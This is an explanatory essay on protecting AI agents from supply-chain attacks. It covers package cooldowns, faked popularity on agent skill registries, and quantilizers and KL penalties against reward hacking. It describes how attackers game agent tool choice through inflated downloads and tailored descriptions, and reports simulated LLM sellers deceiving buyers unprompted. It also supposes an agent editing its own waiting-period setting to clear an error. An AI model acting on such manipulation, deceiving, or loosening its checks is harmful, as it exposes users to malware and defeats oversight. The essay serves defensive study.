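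ChainDrop's first packages also had valid provenance, because the attacker had taken over the maintainer's GitHub account and published them through the projects' real release systems. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) explains that provenance can accurately record a malicious source.

Waiting one day would have avoided keyv's harmful version and probably the others. But the ChainDrop attacker also planted commands in keyv's repository that run when a developer opens it in a popular code editor or starts a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An agent that copied the repository to read the source could have triggered the malware without installing the package, and a minimum age for package versions would not have prevented that.

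Attackers can also change what an old version number refers to. Schneider describes how attackers redirected existing version labels of the security scanner Trivy to harmful code, an attack that may have led to the LiteLLM compromise. Kovacs (2026), in *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI*, reports that a hacker used a developer's account to replace the downloadable programs of a cloud company's command-line tool. A version can therefore look months old when its contents are new. The remedy is to record a cryptographic fingerprint of the contents and refuse anything that doesn't match. TanStack now does this for the outside components of its release system.

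### Ten attacks and the case for a week

The developer William Woodruff made the case for waiting in a November 2025 post, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. Willison (2025) credits him with naming the practice. Woodruff examined ten attacks on software supply chains. Eight were discovered less than a week after they began, so a seven-day wait would have protected users from them. A 14-day wait would have stopped all but the xz attack, which took five weeks to come to light. These counts come from passages that insanitybit (2025), a blogger who opposes waiting periods, quotes in order to dispute.

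Ten attacks is a small sample. Even in a random sample, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and this sample was not random. Woodruff could include only attacks that somebody had found, and an attack that stays hidden for two years is less likely to be on such a list than one that lasts two hours. This bias makes waiting look better than it is. The npm campaign that Arghire reported in October 2026 had been running for more than three years. However, the attackers had created the packages themselves, so a preference for established packages might have screened some of them out.

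The attacks on LiteLLM, axios, TanStack and keyv are somewhat better evidence, because they happened after Woodruff made the argument. People found all four within hours, but these examples still leave out any attacks that nobody found.

A more serious objection is that attackers will adapt. insanitybit argues that a seven-day wait works on past attacks because attackers could assume their targets updated quickly, and nobody knows what they would have done otherwise. One participant in the online discussion of Woodruff's post suggested that an attacker could write malware that can be detected only when it runs, and add a timer that keeps it dormant until the usual waiting period has passed. Scanners could respond by running the package on a machine with a false date, but the attacker could then make the malware fetch the real date from the internet.

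Woodruff, writing as yossarian in the same discussion, conceded that the method was biased. Woodruff wrote that the figure describes what happened and isn't a forecast, and that even half that effectiveness would make waiting an extremely good defence. Woodruff also doubted that attackers could easily go undetected for longer, because compromised packages that are less popular take longer to catch but do less damage.

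An attacker who keeps malware dormant for a week risks detection, because scanners have that week to examine the code and the maintainer has it to notice a release that nobody on the project made. A timer also hides only what the malware does. The public warning about TanStack identified the harmful versions by an odd entry in their list of dependencies, which would have been there even if the malware had been dormant. So adaptation will probably make waiting less useful but still worthwhile, at least against attackers who rely on a stolen account.

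A waiting period helps much less when the maintainer is the attacker, since there is no rightful owner to notice the harmful release. Woodruff calls this the nightmare scenario and guesses that for every such maintainer in a year, there might be ten compromised packages and a thousand packages with deceptively similar names.

### If everyone waits

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects that waiting works only because other people don't wait. They install the new release and get hacked, the registry removes it, and those who waited update a few days later. On this view, if everyone waited, nobody would find the malicious code until the waiting period ended.

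Whether that is right depends on who finds the attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that scanners find a given attack at a rate of 2 a day, and users find it at a rate of 4 a day when they all install new releases immediately. The combined rate is 6 a day, so the mean time to detection is 4 hours. If every user waits, only the scanners are left and the mean rises to 12 hours, which is still far below seven days. If detection times follow the usual exponential distribution, the chance that the attack goes undetected for a whole week is e⁻¹⁴, or about one in 1.2 million. For three days, the chance is about one in 400.

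Now suppose the scanners cannot detect the attack at all, and users can find it only by installing it. Suppose also that their chance of finding it is proportional to the number who install it, and that the registry removes it as soon as they find it. The table shows the resulting harm as the number of harmed uses relative to the number of uses on a normal day.

| | Scanners can see the attack: mean time to detection | Harmed uses | Scanners cannot see it: mean time to detection | Harmed uses |
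|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody waits | 4 hours | 17% of a day's uses | 6 hours | 25% of a day's uses |
| 90% wait a week | 10 hours | 4% | 2.4 days | 25% |
| Everyone waits a week | 12 hours | almost none | 7 days and 6 hours | 25% |

The last column doesn't change because, when an attack can be discovered only through use, it takes the same number of victims on average to discover it, however many people wait. When 90% of users wait, most of those victims are among the other 10%. If everyone waits, the same harm happens a week later. Paterson is therefore right about attacks that scanners miss, but not about those they catch.

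The evidence suggests that scanners and researchers catch a good share of attacks. In carlana's thread on Paterson's essay, Woodruff replied that people who wait are relying on security companies, which have a financial interest in finding malware first. These firms discovered the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, and although there were victims, finding the malware in time did not depend on them. Socket's six-minute warning about the axios dependency fits this account. This evidence doesn't show what share of all attacks scanners miss, because attacks that everybody missed are not in the data. If scanners miss one attack in ten, universal waiting prevents at most about nine in ten, and a longer wait would not improve much on that.

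Some critics would rather change the registry than ask every project to wait. Paterson argues that publishing a package is separate from distributing it, and that a registry could hold new uploads in a queue between the two steps. A commenter on *Dependency cooldowns are unfair; we should use phased rollouts instead* suggested letting only security scanners access a new release until they had cleared it. A queue would protect people who have never heard of waiting periods, but like a waiting period, it would not stop a malicious release that the scanners failed to detect.

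A firm can also do some of the testing itself. One participant in the discussion of Woodruff's post suggested running the newest versions in a test system that holds few secrets and only short-lived credentials. Malware could steal little there, and the firm could watch how the package behaves. A company with a hundred calendar agents could run one this way and have the other 99 wait to update.

### Choosing the period and the exceptions

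The length of the wait should depend mainly on how quickly scanners work. Let h be the expected harm from adopting every release the moment it appears, counting only attacks that scanners can find. Let c be the cost of each day's delay, and let s be the number of detections a day. The cost of waiting T days is then

h · e^(−sT) + c · T,

which is lowest at T = ln(hs/c)/s. If h is 1,000 times c and s is 2, the best wait is 3.8 days. Ten times as much potential harm adds only about 1.2 days, but halving the scanners' speed raises the best wait to 6.9 days.

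Common advice falls in the same range. Datadog Security Labs calculates that a 12-hour wait would have blocked both the Nx and the axios attacks, but it treats that as a bare minimum and describes a week as the usual recommendation. GitHub sets a default of three days in Dependabot, its tool for proposing updates. Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* argues that no waiting period is perfect and that inspecting each release makes more sense. Sonatype sells a product that inspects releases. The two measures are compatible, however, and waiting gives inspectors time to work.

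Urgent security fixes need an exception to the waiting period. When a flaw is public and attackers are using it, a week's delay can be more dangerous than installing a new release. Dependabot and its competitor Renovate both propose security fixes without waiting. insanitybit points out that an attacker could abuse this exception by reporting a flaw in the old version to hurry people onto a malicious one. Woodruff answered that a maintainer has to approve a security notice on GitHub. That stops an outsider, but not someone who has taken over the maintainer's account, as ChainDrop's attacker had. An agent should therefore skip the wait only if a source independent of the publisher confirms the flaw, and only for the version that fixes it.

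The wait must also cover indirect dependencies, the packages that a package itself requires. Two of the libraries that ChainDrop poisoned are components of ESLint, a widely used tool for checking JavaScript code. An agent could have chosen a year-old version of ESLint that morning and still received a component published minutes earlier, if that version accepted newer releases of the component. A lockfile, which records the exact version of every package in a project, prevents this once it exists, and the waiting period then applies whenever somebody updates it. The programming language Go instead picks the lowest version that satisfies every package's stated requirements, so the developers of at least one of those packages have already chosen it.

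If the waiting period is set in a project file that the agent can edit, the agent may shorten it to get past an error about a package's age. The setting is safer somewhere the agent cannot write to, with a named person who can approve exceptions and a record of each approval. Some registries don't supply release dates, so the agent also needs a rule for releases of unknown age. Renovate's developers concluded that their tool should propose no update when it cannot tell how old a release is, and an agent can follow the same rule.

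Most of the main package managers, which download and install packages, now have a setting for a waiting period. Nesbitt (2026) surveyed them in March 2026 in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, and Willison (2026) summarised the results and later updated the entry for pip.

| Package manager | Language | Supported since | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| pnpm | JavaScript | 10.16 (September 2025) | `minimumReleaseAge` |
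| Yarn | JavaScript | 4.10.0 (September 2025) | `npmMinimalAgeGate` |
| Bun | JavaScript | 1.3 (October 2025) | `minimumReleaseAge` |
| Deno | JavaScript | 2.6 (December 2025) | `--minimum-dependency-age` |
| uv | Python | 0.9.17 (December 2025) | `--exclude-newer` with a period such as a week |
| npm | JavaScript | 11.10.0 (February 2026) | `min-release-age` |
| pip | Python | 26.1 (April 2026) | `--uploaded-prior-to` with a period |

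The waiting-period settings differ between tools in ways that can cause mistakes. Yarn's is in minutes, so a week is 10,080, and an agent that enters 7 gets a wait of seven minutes. Deno's applies to the commands that update packages or list outdated ones. pnpm, Yarn and uv let users exempt particular packages. This is convenient for a company's own code but risky for a popular outside library, because attackers hijacked popular libraries in all the cases above.

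These settings are still needed alongside waiting periods in update tools such as Dependabot and Renovate, which delay only the updates that the tools themselves propose. An agent that runs an install command bypasses those waiting periods. In the discussion of Woodruff's post, a Renovate developer argued that package managers need to enforce the wait too, and should block even a security fix until somebody explicitly overrides the wait.

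## Telling an earned reputation from a manufactured one

A waiting period gives other people time to find a poisoned release, but it doesn't show that an add-on deserved its popularity. An agent usually sees popularity as a number, such as a download count, that attackers have learned to inflate. The best-documented cases come from ClawHub, the public registry of add-ons for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps.

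### False popularity on ClawHub

The add-ons on ClawHub, called skills, are bundles of instructions. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reports that the registry shows each skill's version history, download count, stars and a summary of security scans. Spira and colleagues counted more than 56,000 skills there. They note that when it is unclear which skill a user means, OpenClaw searches the registry and takes the top result.

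In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, who founded the security firm Dvuln, published a skill called "What Would Elon Do" and inflated its download count to more than 4,000. The Stack reports that it rose to the top of the download chart and that developers in seven countries downloaded it before O'Reilly ended the experiment. The skill only displayed a message telling users they had been hacked. O'Reilly told 404 Media that attackers who take over a trusted developer's account are "hijacking trust they've already placed in someone else". An attacker who fakes a download count gains similar trust without breaking into anyone's account.

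By March the registry had protections around its download counter, but researchers at the security firm Silverfort bypassed them. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* describes a planted skill that offered to schedule meetings and manage email in Outlook, which is close to what the calendar agent needs. The skill also sent the user's name and network domain to Silverfort's server. The researchers added more than 20,000 false downloads, and the skill reached first place in its category. It ran about 3,900 times in six days, in more than 50 cities and inside several public companies. Because that figure counts runs, probably fewer people installed it. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it in less than a day.

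The researchers also asked an OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. It picked theirs, and its stated reason was that the skill had the highest score. This seems to have been a single trial, and a model's explanation of its own choice isn't always reliable, but this one is consistent with how the software works. OpenClaw shows the model a score for each skill, based partly on the skill's download count.

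*Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) gives a formula for ClawHub's ranking:

score = word match + meaning match + 0.08 · log(1 + downloads).

The logarithm keeps very popular skills from dominating every search, but it also means that a forger needs few false downloads. A skill with 4,000 downloads gets 84% of the boost that one with 20,000 gets, and a skill with 100 gets 47%. The study also found that an attacker could do well without false downloads, since skills with the average count of 579 and a small addition to their text outranked the baseline in 74% of cases.

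Criminals were using the same methods at the time. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes the ClawHavoc campaign, in which attackers copied the names of popular skills and inflated downloads and ratings to rank the copies above the originals. Anyone with an account more than a week old could publish skills. By 5 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

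OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes one account that had published 354 skills, including 28 copies of the same automatic updater under slightly different names. Together, the skills had almost 7,000 downloads, and some were among the most downloaded on the registry. An agent that compared five updaters and chose the most popular could have been comparing five copies published by the same criminal.

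### Clean scans, borrowed stars and delayed attacks

ClawHub responded in February by screening skills with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and a scanner called ClawScan. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, then looked for malicious skills that had got through between February and May, and found five that users could still download. At least two displayed a "Pass" verdict from one or more of the checks, although one of these was malware that another firm had disclosed in March. ClawHub removed all five after Unit 42 reported them.

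Two of the five skills contained no conventional malware. One presented itself as a financial adviser and routed every recommendation through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet to push up the price of a token. A scanner that looks for password theft is unlikely to flag either, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a skill serves the person using it.

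In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) compared three scanners' verdicts on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found that the scanners disagreed on 23,702 of them, or 38%. They also found that 78% of skills had no stars and no comments, so having neither is normal and shouldn't count against a skill. Among skills of similar age, the download count was not a stable predictor of whether a skill stayed on the registry.

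A skill can also look popular because of the collection it belongs to. Researchers at AIR made a harmless test skill and got it accepted into a collection with about 36,000 stars on GitHub. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the skill inherited the collection's stars. It also passed the security scanners, because they examined only the skill's own files, while the instructions that mattered were on an outside website. The skill reportedly reached about 26,000 agents, with help from an Instagram advertisement (The Next Web, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*).

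A manufactured reputation is hardest to spot when it comes from real users. In August 2026 the security firm Zenity described attackers who had copied existing skills on another registry, skills.sh. The copies were harmless until they had plenty of downloads, and then the attackers added instructions to steal passwords and keys. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family of these skills had 1.7 million installs, though that figure counts repeat installs by the same users. Zenity (2026) says that one malicious skill went undetected for months, passing 250,000 installs and entering a registry's top 150. Nobody needed to fake those numbers, because real people installed the skills without examining them, and each new user made a skill look safer to the next.

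### What a popularity claim is worth to an agent

The ClawHub cases can't separate the effect of a number from the effect of the list position that results from it, but controlled experiments can. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), the most precise of these, measures in money how far a seller's claim sways a model.

The researchers showed a model two products with the same price, star rating, number of ratings and specifications, and asked which one a customer should buy. They added a one-sentence claim to one product's description, then raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The price difference at that point is the claim's price-equivalent. If it is 10%, the claim is worth as much to the seller as a 10% discount. The audit covered seven models and 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines. Each product appeared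 first equally often, since models tend to favour the first option.

Here are the results for headphones, as a percentage of the price, for the five models that responded to both the claims and the price.

| Added claim | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
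| Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 10.4 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| Number one, over 100,000 customers | 21.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 15.1 |

Small claims had little effect, but large ones were worth a good deal to most of the models. This pattern rewards the biggest lie, since a dishonest seller can claim 100,000 customers as easily as 1,000. The larger claims also used stronger words, so the numbers alone may not explain the jump. At equal prices, GPT-4o always chose the product with the 10,000-customer claim, but it also nearly always chose a product with one extra neutral sentence, which was worth only 2%. A test that used only equal prices would have missed how much more the claim was worth.

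A high price-equivalent doesn't prove that a model is gullible. A true claim carries some information, and a careful human might also pay a little extra for a best-seller. The figure also depends on how sensitive a model is to price. Amazon's Nova Micro still chose the product with the strongest claims at more than double the price, mainly because it hardly reacted to prices. With only six pairs of products in each category, the exact percentages are uncertain. But the models couldn't check any of the claims, and most models still gave the larger claims considerable weight.

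An agent's choice between competing tools can be manipulated in a similar way. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave agents five real tools that could do the same job, so each would get about 20% of the work if the agent chose evenly. Over ten rounds, a second model rewrote one tool's name and description, with feedback after each round on how often the agent had picked it. The tool itself stayed the same, but its share rose to 81.6% with DeepSeek's model and to between 34% and 74% with five others.

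A fixed paragraph of praise and claimed user numbers, adapted from wording that Faghih and colleagues had tested, did even better on most of the models. It raised the tool's share to 89.5% on Grok 3 Mini. An attacker therefore doesn't need feedback from the agent or a second model.

Sneh and colleagues also tested a defence in which the agent's model first rewrites every description in neutral language. This cut the fixed paragraph's share on Grok 3 Mini to 22.7%, close to an even split. It worked less well against the tailored rewrites, which still got 48.6% on DeepSeek and 63.3% on OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS, probably partly because the defence didn't change the tools' names, which can also influence the model's choice. When the attacker practised against the defence, the share on DeepSeek rose to 59.7%.

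*Advertising to Agents* measured how much different kinds of praise sway the two small GPT-5.4 models. Four kinds together raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. A popularity claim alone added 16 to 18 points, but when the study repeated the test on new kinds of task, no single kind of praise had a clear effect. In one task, which was to book a meeting for 40 people, the smaller model sometimes chose a tool limited to five attendees. It did so in 5% of trials when the tool's description was plain and in 35% when the description was full of praise. The larger model never made that mistake.

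The study also found that when two listings were identical, the first one's share was about 72 points higher than the second's. False downloads can therefore sway an agent that never sees the count, because they move the skill up the list. An agent that has learned to distrust popularity would still need to see the options in random order.

Warning models in their instructions that some tools were commercial partners changed the behaviour of only one model in five. Changing how the registry listed the tools had more effect. In tasks with a numerical limit, such as the number of attendees, the smaller GPT-5.4 model chose the capable tool 49% of the time when the registry gave the limits in ordinary prose and included praise for the weaker tool. It did so 88% of the time when the registry showed the limits as separate fields and left out the sales text.

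### Why bought stars did not sway human developers

People seem to have resisted a similar trick. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (Shen and Sood, 2026) reports two experiments run in 2023 on real Python packages. The researchers picked 100 packages at random from 622 new ones whose code was on GitHub. Their acquaintances gave stars to all 100, and 25 also got 50 bought stars each. The typical package gained 19 stars from acquaintances alone, or 69 with the bought ones. Over the following months, the researchers found no detectable difference in downloads between the 100 packages and the rest.

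In one experiment, researchers downloaded each of 4,814 packages 100 times and compared them with 19,102 packages they left alone. This raised the typical package's recorded downloads but did not lead other people to download it more.

Shen and Sood offer two explanations. The first is that a developer who picks a bad package has to live with it, and so has a reason to read the documentation and check whether anyone maintains the code. They contrast this with an earlier experiment in an online music market, where showing download counts did make popular songs more popular, but where a listener loses very little by choosing a bad song. The second is that developers know stars are for sale. A signal is informative only if it is hard to produce without the quality it stands for, and people learn to discount one that anybody can buy.

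An agent may have neither protection, because it usually doesn't have to maintain what it installs and may read nothing except the listing. Its training data probably included many articles about fake stars, but it may not think of the trick while doing something else.

However, the experiments on people and agents differ in other ways that could explain much of the gap. A new package with 69 extra stars is still obscure, whereas Silverfort's skill had 20,000 downloads and ranked first in its category. The agents also had to choose between options that were otherwise nearly the same, so even a slight preference would show up, while the developers could ignore the package, and most of them probably never saw it. Shen and Sood kept their changes small for ethical reasons, and they say they can't rule out an effect at the scale of a commercial campaign. People did download O'Reilly's skill once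 it topped the chart.

Nobody appears to have tested people and agents on the same choice with the same false popularity counts. Until somebody does, it is safer to assume that agents are at least as easy to fool as people, and to keep popularity counts out of the final choice.

### Sellers who build trust in order to betray it

The usual risk with a supplier is that it takes the money and sends poor goods or none. Buyers rely on ratings from earlier customers, but the supplier may have produced the ratings itself, or may have earned them honestly and now intend to cheat.

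Fake ratings are easy to produce if anyone can open an account. In Shen and Sood's experiment, all the bought stars came from accounts created around the same date. An agent could look for such patterns, but a forger can avoid them by opening accounts gradually. Requiring a purchase before each rating makes forgery more expensive, though perhaps not by much. Suppose a marketplace takes a 10% fee, and a seller uses false accounts to buy its own $20 product. The seller gets the rest of the money back, so each rating costs $2, and 300 perfect ratings cost $600. Faking a single $10,000 sale would cost $1,000. An agent about to place a large order should therefore look for ratings from large orders and give little weight to hundreds of small ones.

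Honest ratings don't rule out betrayal, because a supplier earns a profit while building its record. Suppose a supplier makes $500 a month from honest trade and has a 5% chance each month of going out of business anyway. Its expected future profit is about $500 / 0.05 = $10,000, so a purely selfish supplier does better to disappear with any advance payment larger than that. If it can return under a new name and rebuild its record in four months, cheating costs it only about $2,000 in lost profit. An agent can't tell from a 4.9-star rating how much it can safely pay in advance, because that depends on what the supplier would lose by cheating.

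Real sellers behave worse when they are about to leave a market. A study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, cited in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), found that negative feedback rose by 44% before sellers left the site.

Lei and colleagues then built a simulated market in which GPT-4o played both the sellers and the buyers. Each seller privately chose to make a good or a poor product and chose which quality to advertise. Buyers saw the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, and learned the true quality only after paying. When ratings were the buyers' only protection, sellers misrepresented their goods without being told to.

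In a second version of the market, sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which the study calls a warrant. A buyer could pay a small fee to challenge the claim, and if it was false, the seller lost the deposit to the buyer. The seller's profit on each sale was

profit = price − production cost − deposit lost.

For example, suppose a product advertised as good sells for $10. A good one costs $6 to make and a poor one costs $2, so an honest sale earns $4 and a dishonest one $8. If the seller puts down a $10 deposit, the seller loses $2 on a dishonest sale that the buyer challenges. Lying then earns less than honesty as long as buyers challenge more than 40% of false claims. Buyers have a reason to challenge because they receive the deposit minus the fee. In the simulation, deposits reduced deception and left the market as a whole better off, even when sellers were under financial pressure.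 An earlier experiment with AI sellers and human buyers had similar results.

Ratings in this market also appeared after a delay, as they often do in real ones. If a seller ships 50 items a round and ratings take three rounds to appear, it can cheat 150 customers before the first complaint is visible. A deposit protects all of those customers, including the first, but it has to be large enough to cover the order, and somebody independent has to hold it and decide disputes.

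Buying agents also tend to consider few sellers. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents acting for customers searched for restaurants or building contractors, messaged agents acting for the businesses, and paid for an order. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result when they were given the three businesses that best matched each request, but did less well when they had to search for themselves. Longer lists of businesses led to worse results, and most models contacted only a few of the businesses listed.

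The shortlist may be the greatest weakness. A seller that uses a fake reputation to get into the first few results has beaten most of its honest competitors before the agent compares anything. A marketplace can help by building the shortlist from facts it has checked itself.

### Ranking signals by what they cost to fake

An agent can't investigate every publisher, but it can consider what a forger would have to do to produce each sign of trust, and rely most on the signs that are hardest to fake.

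| Signal | What a forger needs | How to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Praise or user numbers in the description | A sentence | Ignore it |
| Downloads, stars and search position | Little money or effort | Use them to find candidates, never to choose |
| A clean security scan | Harm that the scanner doesn't recognise | Reject on a credible alarm, but give little credit for a pass |
| An old account with a steady history | Patience, or a stolen account | Give some credit |
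| Ratings from paying customers | The marketplace's fee on each false sale | Give credit up to the size of the orders rated |
| A link from an independent organisation's own website | Deceiving that organisation or breaking into its site | Give a lot of credit |
| A deposit held by a third party | The deposit itself | Rely on it up to the amount of the deposit |

The order can change, because people have more reason to forge a signal once agents rely on it. Several signs may also come from a single forgery. False downloads can produce a high count, which can lead to a high place in the list and then to real installs. An agent that treats these as three separate recommendations counts the same forgery three times.

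Suppose the calendar agent searches ClawHub for a skill that will email clients when a meeting moves. The top result has 20,000 downloads and a clean scan. Its publisher, whose account is three weeks old, describes it as the most trusted calendar skill. A lower result has 2,000 downloads. Its publisher has a two-year history elsewhere, and the company that makes the firm's calendar links to the skill from its help pages.

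A rough calculation shows how much the link matters. By February 2026, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, which then held just over 10,700, so the odds that a random skill was harmless were about 12 to 1. Screening has changed since then, but the figure will do as a starting point. The other numbers are invented. Suppose 10% of harmless skills have a very high download count, and 20% of malicious skills do because their publishers faked it. Suppose also that calendar companies link to 30% of harmless calendar skills and, through mistakes or break-ins, to 0.3% of malicious ones.

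A high count then halves the odds that a skill is harmless, since it is twice as common among malicious skills. The missing link lowers them a little more. For the top result this gives

12 × (10 / 20) × (70 / 99.7) ≈ 4.2,

so the odds are about 4 to 1, and there is nearly a one-in-five chance that the skill is malicious. For the skill with the link,

12 × (90 / 80) × (30 / 0.3) = 1,350,

so the chance is less than one in a thousand. Nearly all of the difference comes from the link. If attackers could get such links for 3% of malicious skills instead of 0.3%, the odds would drop to 135 to 1, which is still far better than the popular skill's. (The calculation treats the two signals as independent among harmless skills and among malicious ones.)

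The agent should start at the calendar company's help pages and follow the link from there to the registry. Searching the registry first would expose it to the sales text and the ranking, and might lead it to a copy with a similar name. Island, a maker of secure web browsers, found a fake copy of a well-known skill collection. The copy had 63 stars, enough to look real to somebody who didn't know that the original had more than 67,000.

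The agent should then confirm that the publisher's name and the address match the link exactly, and check the scan results for warnings. Since a hijacker could still take over the real publisher's account, the agent should install a version that has been out longer than the waiting period and whose fingerprint matches the record.

Often, especially for an unusual task, no skill will have a signal that is hard to fake. In that case, the agent shouldn't fall back on download counts. It can try a skill in a test account with no client data, or tell the person in charge that it found several popular options but no good evidence for any of them.

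## Choosing a training objective that keeps an agent near known behaviour

The calendar agent now has a sensible procedure for choosing an add-on, but a developer still has to train it to follow the procedure when a shortcut would score better. In reward training, a model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

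A score is only a stand-in for what the developer wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites an agent in a boat-racing game that collected points by circling in a lagoon and lost every race. If the calendar agent is rewarded whenever the client's message arrives, it earns the same reward for using an add-on that also copies the client list as for using one that doesn't.

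Several formal proposals limit this kind of damage by keeping the agent near a base policy, a model of how trusted people or systems act. When an agent chooses routes, the base policy could model which packages and suppliers a firm's experienced staff have chosen. The proposals come with proofs, but each proof depends on assumptions that an adversary may be able to break.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in 2015. It ranks the actions the base policy might take by their estimated value, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its base probability. With q = 1, it imitates the base policy. As q shrinks, it comes closer to always taking the top-ranked action.

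Keeping a fraction q of the probability and scaling it up to 100% multiplies the probability of any action by at most 1/q:

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q,

where D(a) is the base policy's probability of taking action a and Q(a) is the quantilizer's. If costs are never negative, multiplying both sides by the cost of each action and adding up gives

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ expected cost of the base policy / q.

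MIRI's *New paper* explains that a 0.1-quantilizer therefore causes, on average, at most ten times as much harm as its base policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times as much. If the staff's choices cause an average of $2 of hidden harm per job, a 0.1-quantilizer causes at most $20 per job on average. This limit holds even if the developer doesn't know which actions are harmful.

Quantilization protects well against obscure routes. If staff would pick a new impostor once in 10,000 jobs, a 0.1-quantilizer picks it at most once in 1,000, however persuasive its description.

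A quantilizer is poor protection against a poisoned route that people already use. Suppose staff choose a certain add-on 5% of the time, an attacker hijacks it, and its features still rank it in the top tenth. The quantilizer then chooses it with probability 0.05 / 0.1, or half the time. This is within the guarantee, which allows up to ten times the staff's rate. If staff choose the add-on 60% of the time and it ranks first, the quantilizer always chooses it. The guarantee doesn't prevent this because its limit, 0.6 / 0.1 = 6, is above 1.

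The $2 figure is also out of date from the night of the hijack, because the guarantee is relative to the base policy's current cost, and the firm measured that cost before the hijack.

An adversary without a popular route can offer many rarely chosen ones, because their probabilities add up. One ClawHub account published 28 copies of the same updater. If staff would pick each copy 0.2% of the time and all 28 ranked in the top tenth, a 0.1-quantilizer would install one of them 56% of the time.

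The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes several choices in a row. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a harmful plan needs three unusual steps and staff would take each one 1% of the time. They would then complete the plan once in a million jobs. A 0.1-quantilizer that chooses between whole plans completes it at most once in 100,000 jobs. One that chooses each step separately can take each step 10% of the time, and so complete the plan once in 1,000 jobs. The developer should therefore apply the method to whole plans.

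*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee is the best available when actions may be far worse than their scores suggest but not far better. If hidden harms are limited and hidden benefits are not, either pure imitation or pure optimisation gives a better guarantee. If neither is limited, only imitation has any guarantee. Choosing software fits the first case fairly well, because a package can do enormous hidden damage but seldom does enormous hidden good.

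Carey's experiments were less encouraging. In three simulated games with deliberately flawed scores, quantilizers beat agents that simply maximised the score. In one game, the score rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and the maximising agent learned to fall over. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in that game, and only with q at 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including the only game of the three to which the guarantee applied.

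Best-of-N selection, a related method common in practice, draws N actions from the base policy and takes the one with the highest score. If the base policy picks the hijacked add-on 5% of the time and the add-on has the highest score, best-of-N picks it with probability 1 − 0.95ᴺ. That is 40% when N is 10 and 98% when N is 75. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar problem in models that control robots. As N grew, the method increasingly selected actions whose scores were too high. With N at 75, spreading the choice over several high-scoring actions reduced the problem, but spreading it very widely lost most of the benefit of selection.

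Everitt and colleagues found that quantilising can also help when the scores are corrupt, provided that good options far outnumber corrupt ones. If 50 packages have high scores and an attacker has poisoned two, an agent that gives all 50 an equal chance picks a poisoned one 4% of the time. Equal chances remove the advantage of hijacking a favourite package, but they help attackers who can easily publish many packages. If the attacker adds 50 fakes with high scores, the chance of picking a malicious package rises to 52%.

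### Penalties for leaving the base policy

A more common method subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent departs from the base policy. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) · log(π(x) / π₀(x)),

where π(x) is the agent's probability of doing x and π₀(x) is the base policy's. It is zero if the two are identical, and infinite if the agent ever does something the base policy never does. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise

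average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The developer chooses λ, the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(r(x) / λ),

where r(x) is the reward for x. The agent starts from the base policy and shifts probability towards whatever scores well.

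Suppose again that the hijacked add-on has 5% of the base probability, and that its reward is 1 point higher than that of every alternative. The agent chooses it 12.5% of the time with λ = 1, 28% with λ = 0.5, and 74% with λ = 0.25. A developer who relaxes the penalty so that the agent can learn more from the reward also gives more influence to anyone who can manipulate the reward.

The penalty for always choosing one route is log(1/π₀), which is small when the route is popular.

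| Poisoned route's share of the base policy | Highest share under a 0.1-quantilizer | KL cost of always choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 6.9 nats |
| 5% | 50% | 3.0 nats |
| 60% | 100% | 0.5 nats |

Both methods resist an attacker who lures the agent to an obscure package, and neither gives much resistance when the attacker hijacks a favourite.

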